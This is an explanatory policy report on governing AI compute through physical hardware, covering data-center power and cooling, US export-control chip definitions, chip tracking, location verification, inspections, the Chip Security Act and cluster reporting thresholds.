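# The physical boundary of AI compute governance: chips, facilities, power and cooling

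## What an AI training facility contains and what governing a part of it means

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware that supplies the computing power, or "compute", for training and running AI models. Its tools include export controls on advanced chips, requirements to report large training runs, and proposed international agreements under which inspectors would check how each country uses its data centers. Any such rule must specify what it applies to. An AI data center contains racks of specialized chips, electrical equipment, a refrigeration plant, backup generators, networks and several layers of software, and a government could in principle regulate any of them. Throughout this report, the operator is the party that runs the facility, and the verifier is an outside party that checks whether the operator complies.

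*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a facility that is small by current standards, with the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It draws about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly what 10,000 American homes use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI data centers, lists sites from just under 50 MW to more than 1,000 MW. These larger sites have the same main parts as the small facility.

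### Units

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison, and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are rival designs. Many people call all accelerators GPUs because Nvidia's developed from graphics chips. A cluster is a set of accelerators joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one job. They are usually in one building because distance slows communication. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, for any computing power that works as a single system, even if it is spread across several locations.

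A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, which is easily confused with it, measures speed in operations per second. Figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* show the difference. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, each capable of around 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, for a total of 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Running at full speed for a day, that cluster would perform about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Training Grok 4, a later model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the same cluster would have needed more than two years. Laws that use FLOP, such as the EU's AI Act, apply to a model's training, while laws that use FLOP/s apply to the machines.

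An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever chips supply it. The unit lets an analyst add up chips of different generations and brands, with some loss of accuracy. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a chip that excels at one task may do much worse at another. US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance, which also takes account of the length of the numbers a chip handles. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that roughly 15 million H100-equivalents had been delivered to customers by late 2025. The example facility would hold less than a thousandth of that stock.

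Dividing 10 MW by 10,000 gives a rough rule of thumb of about 1 kilowatt (kW) per H100-equivalent. Sastry and colleagues cite 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, or nearly 1.3 kW per chip before networking, storage and cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW each. Newer hardware does more work per watt. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's planned Fairwater site to need 3.3 gigawatts for about 5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.66 kW each. The rule therefore understates the power needed by a facility using actual H100s and overstates it for one using the latest chips.

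### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches the chip through a chain of conversions. Each step lowers the voltage and, because power is voltage times current, raises the current. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a survey by power engineers at Aalborg University, traces the chain in detail.

Power arrives from the grid at medium voltage, in the thousands of volts. A transformer lowers it to a few hundred volts of alternating current, typically 480 in the United States. Some operators also generate power on site; OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own natural gas plant and connect to the grid later. The transformer feeds an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries with electronics that takes over at once if the grid fails and runs until slower backup sources, usually diesel generators, start. The plans for one of the data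 centers in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 diesel generators.

From there the power goes to the racks, the metal cabinets that hold the servers. Converters turn it into direct current, conventionally at 48 volts. Designers are moving to 800 volts because some racks will soon draw a megawatt, which would require about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts. Inside the rack, converters in each tray of computing equipment lower the voltage to around 12 volts, and regulators next to the accelerator lower it to about 1 volt.

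An engineer could put a meter or a switch at almost any point on this path. One at the grid connection would cover the whole site, including pumps and lights, but not power the operator generates on site. One at a rack would cover a few dozen accelerators, and one on a tray only a handful.

Only part of the 10 MW reaches the computing equipment. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total power a facility draws divided by the power its computing equipment draws. If the equipment in the example facility takes 7.1 MW, the PUE is 10 ÷ 7.1, or about 1.4, and the other 2.9 MW goes to cooling, conversion losses and lighting. Epoch AI uses 1.4 for large AI data centers at peak operation, whereas operators normally quote PUE as an average over a year. Less specialised sites can have a much higher PUE. For data centers that rent space to many tenants, Song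 and colleagues use a breakdown in which computing equipment takes only 56 percent of the power, which implies a PUE near 1.8.

Only part of the 7.1 MW reaches the accelerators. Based on the specifications of a recent Nvidia system, Epoch AI adds 53 percent to the accelerators' own draw for everything else inside the servers, then another 14 percent for equipment outside them, such as network switches. Multiplying these factors by the 1.4 ratio of 10 MW to 7.1 MW (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4) gives 2.44, so about 4.1 MW of the original 10 MW would reach the accelerators.

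The same Nvidia system puts 72 accelerators in a rack that draws more than 100 kW, compared with about 10 kW for a rack in an ordinary data center. The example facility could power at most about sixty of these racks, which would hold roughly 4,300 accelerators. That is still about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because each chip of that generation does the work of more than two H100s. A verifier would therefore find far fewer than 10,000 chips in the facility.

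### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. In an ordinary data center, fans and air conditioning carry the heat away. Air can't remove it fast enough from racks this dense, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips. The warm coolant then flows to a coolant distribution unit, which transfers the heat to a separate loop of water. That water runs to a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator and moves the heat out of the building.

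The last step has two common forms. A water-cooled chiller passes the heat to another water loop, which ends in a cooling tower where some of the water evaporates. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air across its coils and evaporates no water. For a site of about 10 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten expect cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. Cooling can take 10 to 20 percent of a data center's power, according to Song and colleagues. A chip can change its power draw in under a millisecond, but the water loops respond far more slowly.

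### Control software and networks

Several layers of software run this plant. Firmware, the low-level code stored with a device, starts the accelerator and controls its basic functions. Each server's operating system and drivers run above it. A job scheduler assigns tasks to accelerators, and access software at the edge of the network controls who may submit tasks. Separate controllers run the power converters, pumps and chillers. These need not be connected to the computing software; Song and colleagues discuss sites where the job scheduler operates independently of the cooling controllers. Records from the cooling plant would then show that the chips were hot, but not whose job heated them.

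The facility also has two kinds of network. One links the accelerators to each other, within a rack and between racks. Training depends on it because thousands of accelerators perform the same computation on different data in lockstep and must keep exchanging results. The other connects the site to the outside world, carrying users' instructions and data in and answers or finished models out. Cutting the outside connection would shut out remote users, but a training run already under way could continue if its data were on site. Cutting the links between accelerators would break up the cluster, although each chip would still work.

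### Why rules address computing hardware at all

Sastry and colleagues make the standard case for governing compute. Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information. Once someone has published an algorithm, others can copy it with almost no effort and nobody can withdraw it; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Computing power comes from physical objects, and two people cannot use the same chip capacity at once. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months over the thirteen years to 2023, a 350-million-fold increase, and developers kept paying for it because more compute reliably produced more capable models.

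Sastry and colleagues then name four properties that make compute practical to govern. It is detectable because large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips, large buildings and a lot of power. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most simply by unplugging it. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips, and each chip model has a published speed and memory. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, which repeats the argument for diplomats, says that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms produce the fast memory these chips need, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

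The argument has limits, several of which Sastry and colleagues raise. An operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building would not reveal which models the operator trains there. Some specialised but dangerous models need little compute, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount a given capability requires.

A more awkward difficulty is that the four properties do not all belong to the same part of the facility. Much of the detectability comes from buildings, power and cooling, while the concentrated supply chain is a property of chips. People who accept the whole case for governing compute can therefore still disagree about which part to govern. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips rather than data centers, because developers may learn to spread a training run over many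 clusters of about 5,000 chips. Existing data centers could house clusters of that size without new construction, since about 500 sites worldwide already have more than 10 MW of capacity.

### Three roles a part can play

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "govern", which covers three roles a piece of equipment can have. A part is a regulated item when a rule applies to it directly, as export controls apply to accelerators. It is a source of evidence when someone can use it to learn about the operator's activity, and a point of control when someone can use it to stop activity. A part can have any combination of these roles.

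The electricity meter shows why it is useful to keep them apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that hardware-level proposals often start from the fact that large facilities already have one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) bases a verification method on such a meter. The operator has declared one workload, running finished models for users, and the verifier wants to know whether a training run has secretly replaced it. The verifier has only a single series of power readings, taken in the standard case twenty times a second from a meter outside the operator's control.

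In that arrangement the meter is only a source of evidence. Nobody needs a licence to own one, and no rule limits how many a site may have. The law would only need to require the operator or the utility to hand over the readings and forbid anyone to tamper with the device. Using the power supply as a point of control would take a switch, because a meter measures current but does not interrupt it. Electricity itself would become a regulated item only if a law went further, for example by capping the megawatts a site may draw. A proposal to "govern AI through electricity" could mean treating electricity as a source of evidence, a point of control or a regulated item, and these differ greatly in cost and intrusiveness.

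The quality of the evidence is a separate question. Ansari judges that facility power data can be used today for coarse detection, but cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling without other signals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes a related point about tamper-detecting meters fitted to existing hardware, which can provide trustworthy measurements but cannot show what the chips are computing.

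### Four tests for including a part

Whether a rule should cover a part depends on four questions. The first two matter most when the part is a regulated item, the third when it is a source of evidence, and the fourth when it is a point of control, so a part can do badly on one question and still be useful.

Whether a part is necessary for large-scale AI work depends on whether one means the function or the equipment that performs it. Every large cluster must get rid of its heat, but an operator can choose between cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, just as it can buy power from the grid or burn gas on site. A rule that covers only one version of a replaceable part gives operators a reason to switch to another.

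The more uses a part has besides AI training, the more people a rule on it will burden and the more innocent cases a verifier must rule out. A 10 MW load, for example, could be a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines, some drawing as much as 500 MW. Chips raise the same problem at small scales. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that 100 high-end gaming graphics cards have the computational power of 33 H100s, so a rule that covered a few dozen accelerators would also have to deal with equipment sold to the public. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from such rules.

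To count part of a facility, an outsider needs distinct units or a measured quantity such as megawatts, a record that the operator does not control, and a way to convert the count into computing capacity. That conversion can be loose, as the spread around the 1 kW rule shows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a small fraction of all AI compute could fall within a method's margin of error, particularly where the method relies on physical sensors. An error of 5 percent would be harmless in a check on one 10 MW site, but across the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025, it could hide 75 facilities of that size.

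Controlling one part of a facility may stop permitted work along with prohibited work. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power to an entire site as the last resort that still works when every form of monitoring has left doubt. But it also stops the site's permitted work, which may be most of what the site does. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon, dating from 2021 or earlier, that 80 to 90 percent of AI computing went to running finished models rather than training new ones. In a facility with that mix, cutting the power to end one forbidden training run would also cut off every customer using models on the other chips.

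## Which chips count, and how they are traced and located

The accelerator is the part of an AI facility that US law regulates most directly. Exporting an advanced one may require a licence from the Commerce Department. To enforce the licence, officials need a definition they can apply to a particular chip and a way to find out where that chip is a year later. They have the definition, but often can't locate the chip.

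### How US law picks out a chip

US export law sorts goods into numbered classes. Accelerators belong to class 3A090, and computers that contain them belong to class 4A090. The current test for the chips comes from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. BIS had introduced a more complicated test in October 2022, and one commenter objected that only a small group of specialists could follow the rules. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation anyway.

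The test rests mainly on total processing performance (TPP). The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in the arithmetic of AI models. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied. If their lengths differ, the formula uses the longer one.

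Published chip speeds already include the factor of 2, so applying it again would double the TPP. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that work with numbers of different lengths on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. TPP uses a chip's speed on "dense" data. Some chips can skip part of the work when many of the numbers are zero, and manufacturers advertise a higher speed for such "sparse" data.

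A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into 3A090.a, the stricter of two tiers. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A slower chip also falls into this tier if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimetres, so a chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 qualifies if that silicon covers no more than about 270 square millimetres. Without the density test, a buyer could avoid the 4,800 threshold by ordering several small, efficient chips instead of one large one. The second tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with moderate speed and density, such as one with a TPP of 3,000 spread over 1,000 square millimetres.

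A chip's tier determines which destinations require a licence. Chips in 3A090.b need one for the United Arab Emirates and a list of countries that includes China. The Bureau of Industry and Security later expanded the controls on 3A090.a in a rule about the global diffusion of the most advanced AI models. On paper, as of August 2026, chips in 3A090.a need a licence for any destination, with several exceptions.

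The class covers graphics processors, TPUs, programmable chips and custom designs, whatever the manufacturer calls them. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers, which excludes most consumer hardware. The fastest gaming cards are close to that threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that 100 of them are equivalent to 33 H100s, which would give each card a TPP of about 5,200. A card at that level is regulated, although exporters can use a special exception for products outside the data-center market.

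### When the chip goes into a server

A server that contains a controlled chip is controlled too. Class 4A090 in the eCFR covers any computer, assembly or component with at least one chip that reaches the 3A090 thresholds, so one H100 is enough. A server with a hundred chips below the thresholds stays outside the class, however much computing power they have together, because the thresholds apply to each chip separately.

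Applicants for a licence to export AI hardware must still state the total TPP of each item, summed across its chips, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US trade regulations. For a server with eight H100s, the total is 8 × 15,824, or about 126,600. BIS can therefore work out from the applications how much computing capacity companies want to send to each country.

A server's licence also covers the power supplies and cooling parts installed in it. On their own, these parts do not fit either of the two paragraphs that list what 4A090 covers, because both require a qualifying chip, and a power supply or cold plate contains none. The heading of 4A090 also mentions "related equipment" and components for the computers, which leaves some room for argument, but it refers the reader to that list.

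Other parts of the regulations support this narrow reading, since they name such equipment where the drafters wanted to control it. The class for military electronics lists electric fans, heat sinks and transformers. Class 3A003 covers one cooling method, in which nozzles spray a non-conducting fluid onto electronics inside a sealed enclosure. The liquid-cooled plates in current AI racks work differently. Class 4A003 includes some equipment for linking computers at high speed, but exempts passive connections and network access controllers. The AI chip classes do not cover a data center's transformers, pumps and chillers.

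### One chip's route from factory to rack

An H100 bound for a data center in Malaysia starts in Taiwan, where TSMC prints the circuit onto a silicon wafer. Fewer than 20 plants worldwide make cutting-edge AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. TSMC or a specialist packaging company then mounts the processor and its memory in one package.

BIS already applies export controls at this narrow part of the supply chain, where chips are fabricated and packaged. When a fabricator or packager wants to export an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that it is a data-center chip in the 3A090.a tier. The company needs more than the customer's word to overcome this presumption. It can use a datasheet or statement from a chip designer that BIS recognises, or a transistor count below 30 billion. The count must come from a fabricator that does its own packaging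 outside China or from a packaging company that BIS has approved. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several ways the finished H100 can then reach its user. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy complete servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Many buy from resellers, who get their stock from a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. The distributors are easy to list, but the resellers are numerous small firms in many countries. On the longest route, the chip passes from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the final customer.

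Before a server leaves the United States, the exporter must file the shipment details electronically and receive a transaction number. Invoices, air waybills and the carrier's tracking data record the journey, and the receiving warehouse logs the arrival. An auditor can pick chips at random and compare these documents with the licence. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of such checks as low. Companies can forge documents or hide behind other firms, so the checks mainly help confirm that US companies are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

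The record usually ends at resale. Suppose the Malaysian reseller sells the server to a second firm, which ships it to China. The export filing still shows a lawful shipment to Malaysia. Such filings show cumulative exports, not what is at a site today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS requires these logs, with reports twice a year, only from foreign data centers it has approved under a special programme.

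Legal responsibility also weakens at this point. Nvidia and the server builder are liable for a reseller's conduct only if they know it plans to divert the chips, although they may not ignore warning signs or avoid learning the facts. The foreign reseller remains liable under US law, but investigators may need its government's help to see its records. Closer checks on buyers before a sale can expose hidden owners, but they cannot show where the chips go afterwards.

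Smugglers exploit this gap. In a 2025 Transformer article, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald describes the usual pattern. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

A chip registry would replace the scattered documents with one continuous record. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a database of serial numbers and owners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version for international agreements that also records each chip's location and is updated with every sale. For the H100 in the example, the packager could make the first entry. The server builder would link the chip's serial number to the server's, each seller would record the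 next owner, and the data center would confirm the server's arrival and record which rack it is in.

The registry would also have to cover replaced chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, which found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a facility with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year. An operator could report a working chip as scrap and sell it, so the registry would need proof of what happened to each chip that left the facility.

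An unreported sale also makes this record inaccurate. The database still lists the old owner, and the entry looks normal until someone goes to find the chip. Foreign resellers may not cooperate, and in late 2024 millions of AI chips were already in use without any central tracking. The registry would still support other checks, because an inspector who reads a chip's serial number can tell that it is in the wrong building only if a record shows where it belongs.

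### How a chip proves its identity

A chip can prove its identity with a signed message, a process called attestation, which is much harder to fake than a serial number on a sticker. Each advanced AI chip contains a secret number called a private key, and the verifier has a matching public key. The verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip uses its private key to turn that number into a signature, and the verifier uses the public key to confirm that the signature came from that private key. The random number is different each time, so an old signature can't be reused.

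The method fails if someone extracts the private key, because another device could then impersonate the chip from anywhere in the world. H100s have such a key, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states, which could take the hardware apart. New chips with better protection would take at least two years to develop and test. A quicker option would be to put the existing chip and a small secure processor inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. That might take one to two years to develop, plus a year to produce and fit. These delays matter a great deal for a treaty between rival governments, but the present keys may be good enough against a commercial smuggler.

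### Measuring distance by delay

Attestation establishes which chip has replied. The time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Delay-based location verification combines the two:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The landmark server stops the timer and checks the signature.
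4. The verifier converts the round-trip time into the greatest possible distance.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. Since the signal has to go out and back, only half the time counts:

greatest distance in km = (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2) × 200

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip should be just across the border in Malaysia. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away. It cannot be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

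If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit grows to 3,000 km. The area within that distance includes both Hainan and all of Malaysia, so the chip may be in China or the network may be slow. The test can show that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away. Winding cable routes, busy network equipment and the time the chip needs to sign all add to the delay and make the result less precise. Landmarks therefore have to be close to the data centers they check.

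The limit of 200 km per millisecond assumes that signals travel through glass fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so someone could cheat by using a private radio link to shorten the delay. Even at 300 km per millisecond, a 4-millisecond round trip allows a distance of at most 600 km, which still excludes China.

Avellar and Grunewald list other methods of evasion. A smuggler could use private fibre and fast connections to make a chip seem to be somewhere else, add delay to hide its location, or take over a landmark server and falsify the measurements. They recommend dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries and a registry that ties each chip to a site. With the registry, added delay no longer helps, because a chip that should answer within 4 milliseconds fails the check if it takes 30.

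GPS is a poor alternative because its signals are too weak to get through data-center walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer explains. Delay measurement is also cheap. The firmware might cost less than $1 million to develop, and 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed it is working on its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

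The method has a large gap, because a chip without power cannot reply. The verifier learns nothing about a server's location from the time it leaves the factory until someone installs it and connects it to a network. Investigations described by Transformer found that smuggling typically happens during this period, while servers are in transit. If a server goes from a Malaysian warehouse to China, the landmark network records only that the chip has not yet replied.

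A verifier could set a deadline for a chip's first reply and treat a missed deadline as evidence that the chip is missing. By then the chip would be gone, and its new owner could run it for years without contacting a landmark. Delay measurement can't stop the chip from running, which would require a control in its firmware.

### Counting chips on site

Physical checks do not need a working connection to the chip, though most require access to the building. Avellar and Grunewald give each method broad grades for how established it is, how effective it is, and how much access it requires. They call a method "novel" if export-control officials do not yet use it.

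| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Video walkthrough under an auditor's direction | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
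| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location | Novel | High | Not invasive |

Before an on-site inspection, the operator submits its inventory and a map of its racks. The inspector then checks the serial numbers of a random sample of the declared chips. The sample size needed depends on how many missing chips the inspector is willing to overlook. If a share *f* of the declared chips is missing and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If an operator has declared 10,000 chips and secretly sold 100 of them, a sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of revealing a missing chip, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. If the operator has sold a tenth of its chips, a sample of 30 is enough for a 95 percent chance.

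This calculation assumes that the inspector can recognise a genuine chip. A 2026 criminal case shows how an operator might exploit that assumption. US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. In March 2026, Asianet Newsable reported on what appears to be the same case, saying the Justice Department had charged three people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips.

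According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the group had already shipped the real servers to China and set up non-working replicas in their place. The replicas carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. During the inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

The two researchers propose several checks in response. The operator would name its representatives in advance, and inspectors would verify their credentials at the door. Inspectors would also check labels and stickers for tampering and physically probe the equipment to see whether it works. Better still, inspectors could use serial numbers only for a first screening, then request attestation from powered-on chips. A replica with a perfect sticker would fail attestation because it has no private key. The high grade for on-site inspection therefore makes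 sense only if inspectors do more than look, since the alleged replicas were meant to pass a visual check.

Inspections are also expensive, and BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little. They propose reserving visits for high-risk exports and letting accredited private auditors do some of the work, although no accreditation system exists yet.

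Remote video costs less but is easier to stage. The main danger with fixed cameras is that the operator replaces the live feed with synthetic video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that prove their identity cryptographically and placing each in view of at least one other. In a walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and follows the auditor's unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. These instructions make fake video harder to produce but help much less against a physical replica, which looks the same whether the video is live or fake.

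With random return requests, BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there could examine each chip closely and would be much more likely to spot a replica than inspectors in a dim server hall. A chip could fly from southern China to Malaysia well within 48 hours, so meeting the deadline is weak evidence of where the chip had been. Avellar and Grunewald would also require owners to use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which makes it harder to hide where the parcel was sent from.

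They argue that the requests would add little to the repairs data centers already carry out, and that BIS could lend replacement chips. But their evidence comes from A100 and H100 systems, and removing a chip from a liquid-cooled rack also requires disconnecting it from the coolant. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so the programme might start in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

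A site could pass any of these checks and ship its chips out the next day. To cover the time between inspections, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes security cameras and controls at the perimeter. The verifier would count the chips once, then add arrivals and subtract departures. If the cameras missed even one departure, every later total would be wrong until the next full count. Tracking would be easier if governments moved AI chips into a small number of data centers, which they could do without changing who owns the chips.

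Avellar and Grunewald do not grade monitored entrances separately. The closest grade they give is medium, for fixed cameras. They describe a possible improvement used in nuclear inspections, a laser curtain that detects movement across a virtual boundary around guarded items. An operator would then have to deceive the cameras and the lasers at the same time. Before the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on checks of individual facilities, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Counting chips at declared sites can likewise miss chips at undeclared ones.

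### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make some form of chip tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, alongside a bipartisan House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable, its main provisions would require the Commerce Department to mandate location verification for advanced AI chips and study further safeguards, and require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion.

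The bill calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law but doesn't prescribe a technology, so delay measurement would be one option. In December 2026 the journalist Maggie Eastland described the requirement as either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. The choice could matter a great deal because a distance measurement tests the operator's account of where a chip is, while an inventory system may do little more than collect that account, depending on how the department writes the rule.

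Chip companies have raised several objections, including a claim by Nvidia and others in an industry group that chip tracking is untested and possibly infeasible. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's work on its own product have since made that claim harder to defend, although neither shows how well the method would work against determined smugglers.

The timetable is a more practical problem. The version of the bill that Transformer described in 2025 allowed 180 days for implementation, while major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key. One estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, is that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months, which would still leave no room for delay under a 180-day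 limit.

Companies also worry about losing foreign customers. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia responded that they contain no backdoors or "kill switches" that would let someone disable them remotely. Delay measurement requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and it does not expose the data on the chip. But a buyer who distrusts the US government may not believe this and could turn to a Chinese supplier such as Huawei. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, two trade groups, called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility review before any legislation, though such a review would not make foreign buyers trust the technology.

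Nvidia itself has since adopted a form of tracking. Shortly before Eastland's report, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI computing) outside the United States to run a program called Fleet Intelligence, which can show US government auditors where the chips are. The requirement weakens the argument that tracking is impractical, but it does not cover every foreign buyer, and Nvidia could drop it unless a law mandates it.

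On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. People familiar with the negotiations told her that he was the last lawmaker who needed to approve this. The Act was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Even if the Act takes effect and every exported chip stays where it should, a Chinese company could still rent those chips over the internet. A separate Commerce Department rule of November 2026 begins to address this problem.

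## When a group of chips becomes a regulated facility

An export licence can apply to a single H100, but one H100 cannot train a large model. Rules about large-scale computing therefore count chips together. Their drafters must decide how much capacity a group needs before the rule applies, how closely its machines must be connected, and whether the machines must share a site. Two US measures made nearly opposite choices. An executive order of 2023 applied to groups with a very large capacity and a fast network at a single site. The export rule of November 2026 has a capacity threshold less than a hundredth as high, sets no minimum network speed and counts separate sites together.

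### One site, a fast network and 10^20 operations per second

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The department was to write a technical definition of such clusters. Until it did, the requirement applied to machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". Together they needed a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

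"Transitively" means that machines can belong to the same cluster without all being directly connected. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the cluster. Without that word, almost no large cluster would qualify, because data center networks pass traffic through layers of switches.

Using the "theoretical maximum" makes capacity easy to check, since it doesn't depend on how hard the operator runs the chips. But the order did not specify the bit length of the numbers in these operations. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the threshold could mean about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or about 50,500 at 8 bits. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in export controls, largely avoids this ambiguity.

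Either figure was very large for 2023. The cluster that probably trained GPT-4 had less than a thirteenth of the order's threshold capacity. The order also required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster exactly at the threshold would reach that total in 11.6 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40 percent of full speed. A cluster half that size could therefore train a reportable model in two months without being reportable itself, and the government would learn of the run only through the duty to report models.

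The single-site condition made inspection easier, since an inspector could go to one address, count the chips and look at the network. It also let operators easily avoid reporting by splitting their chips between sites. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two cities had no reportable cluster under the 16-bit reading, although it had 120,000 in all. The order did not define "datacenter", so it was unclear whether several buildings on one campus counted as one.

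### Approving sites one by one

A government can also regulate facilities by approving particular sites, without defining a facility by its size. BIS's Validated End-User programme already let exporters ship controlled goods to approved recipients without a separate licence each time. From 2 October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the programme to data centers abroad that wanted advanced chips.

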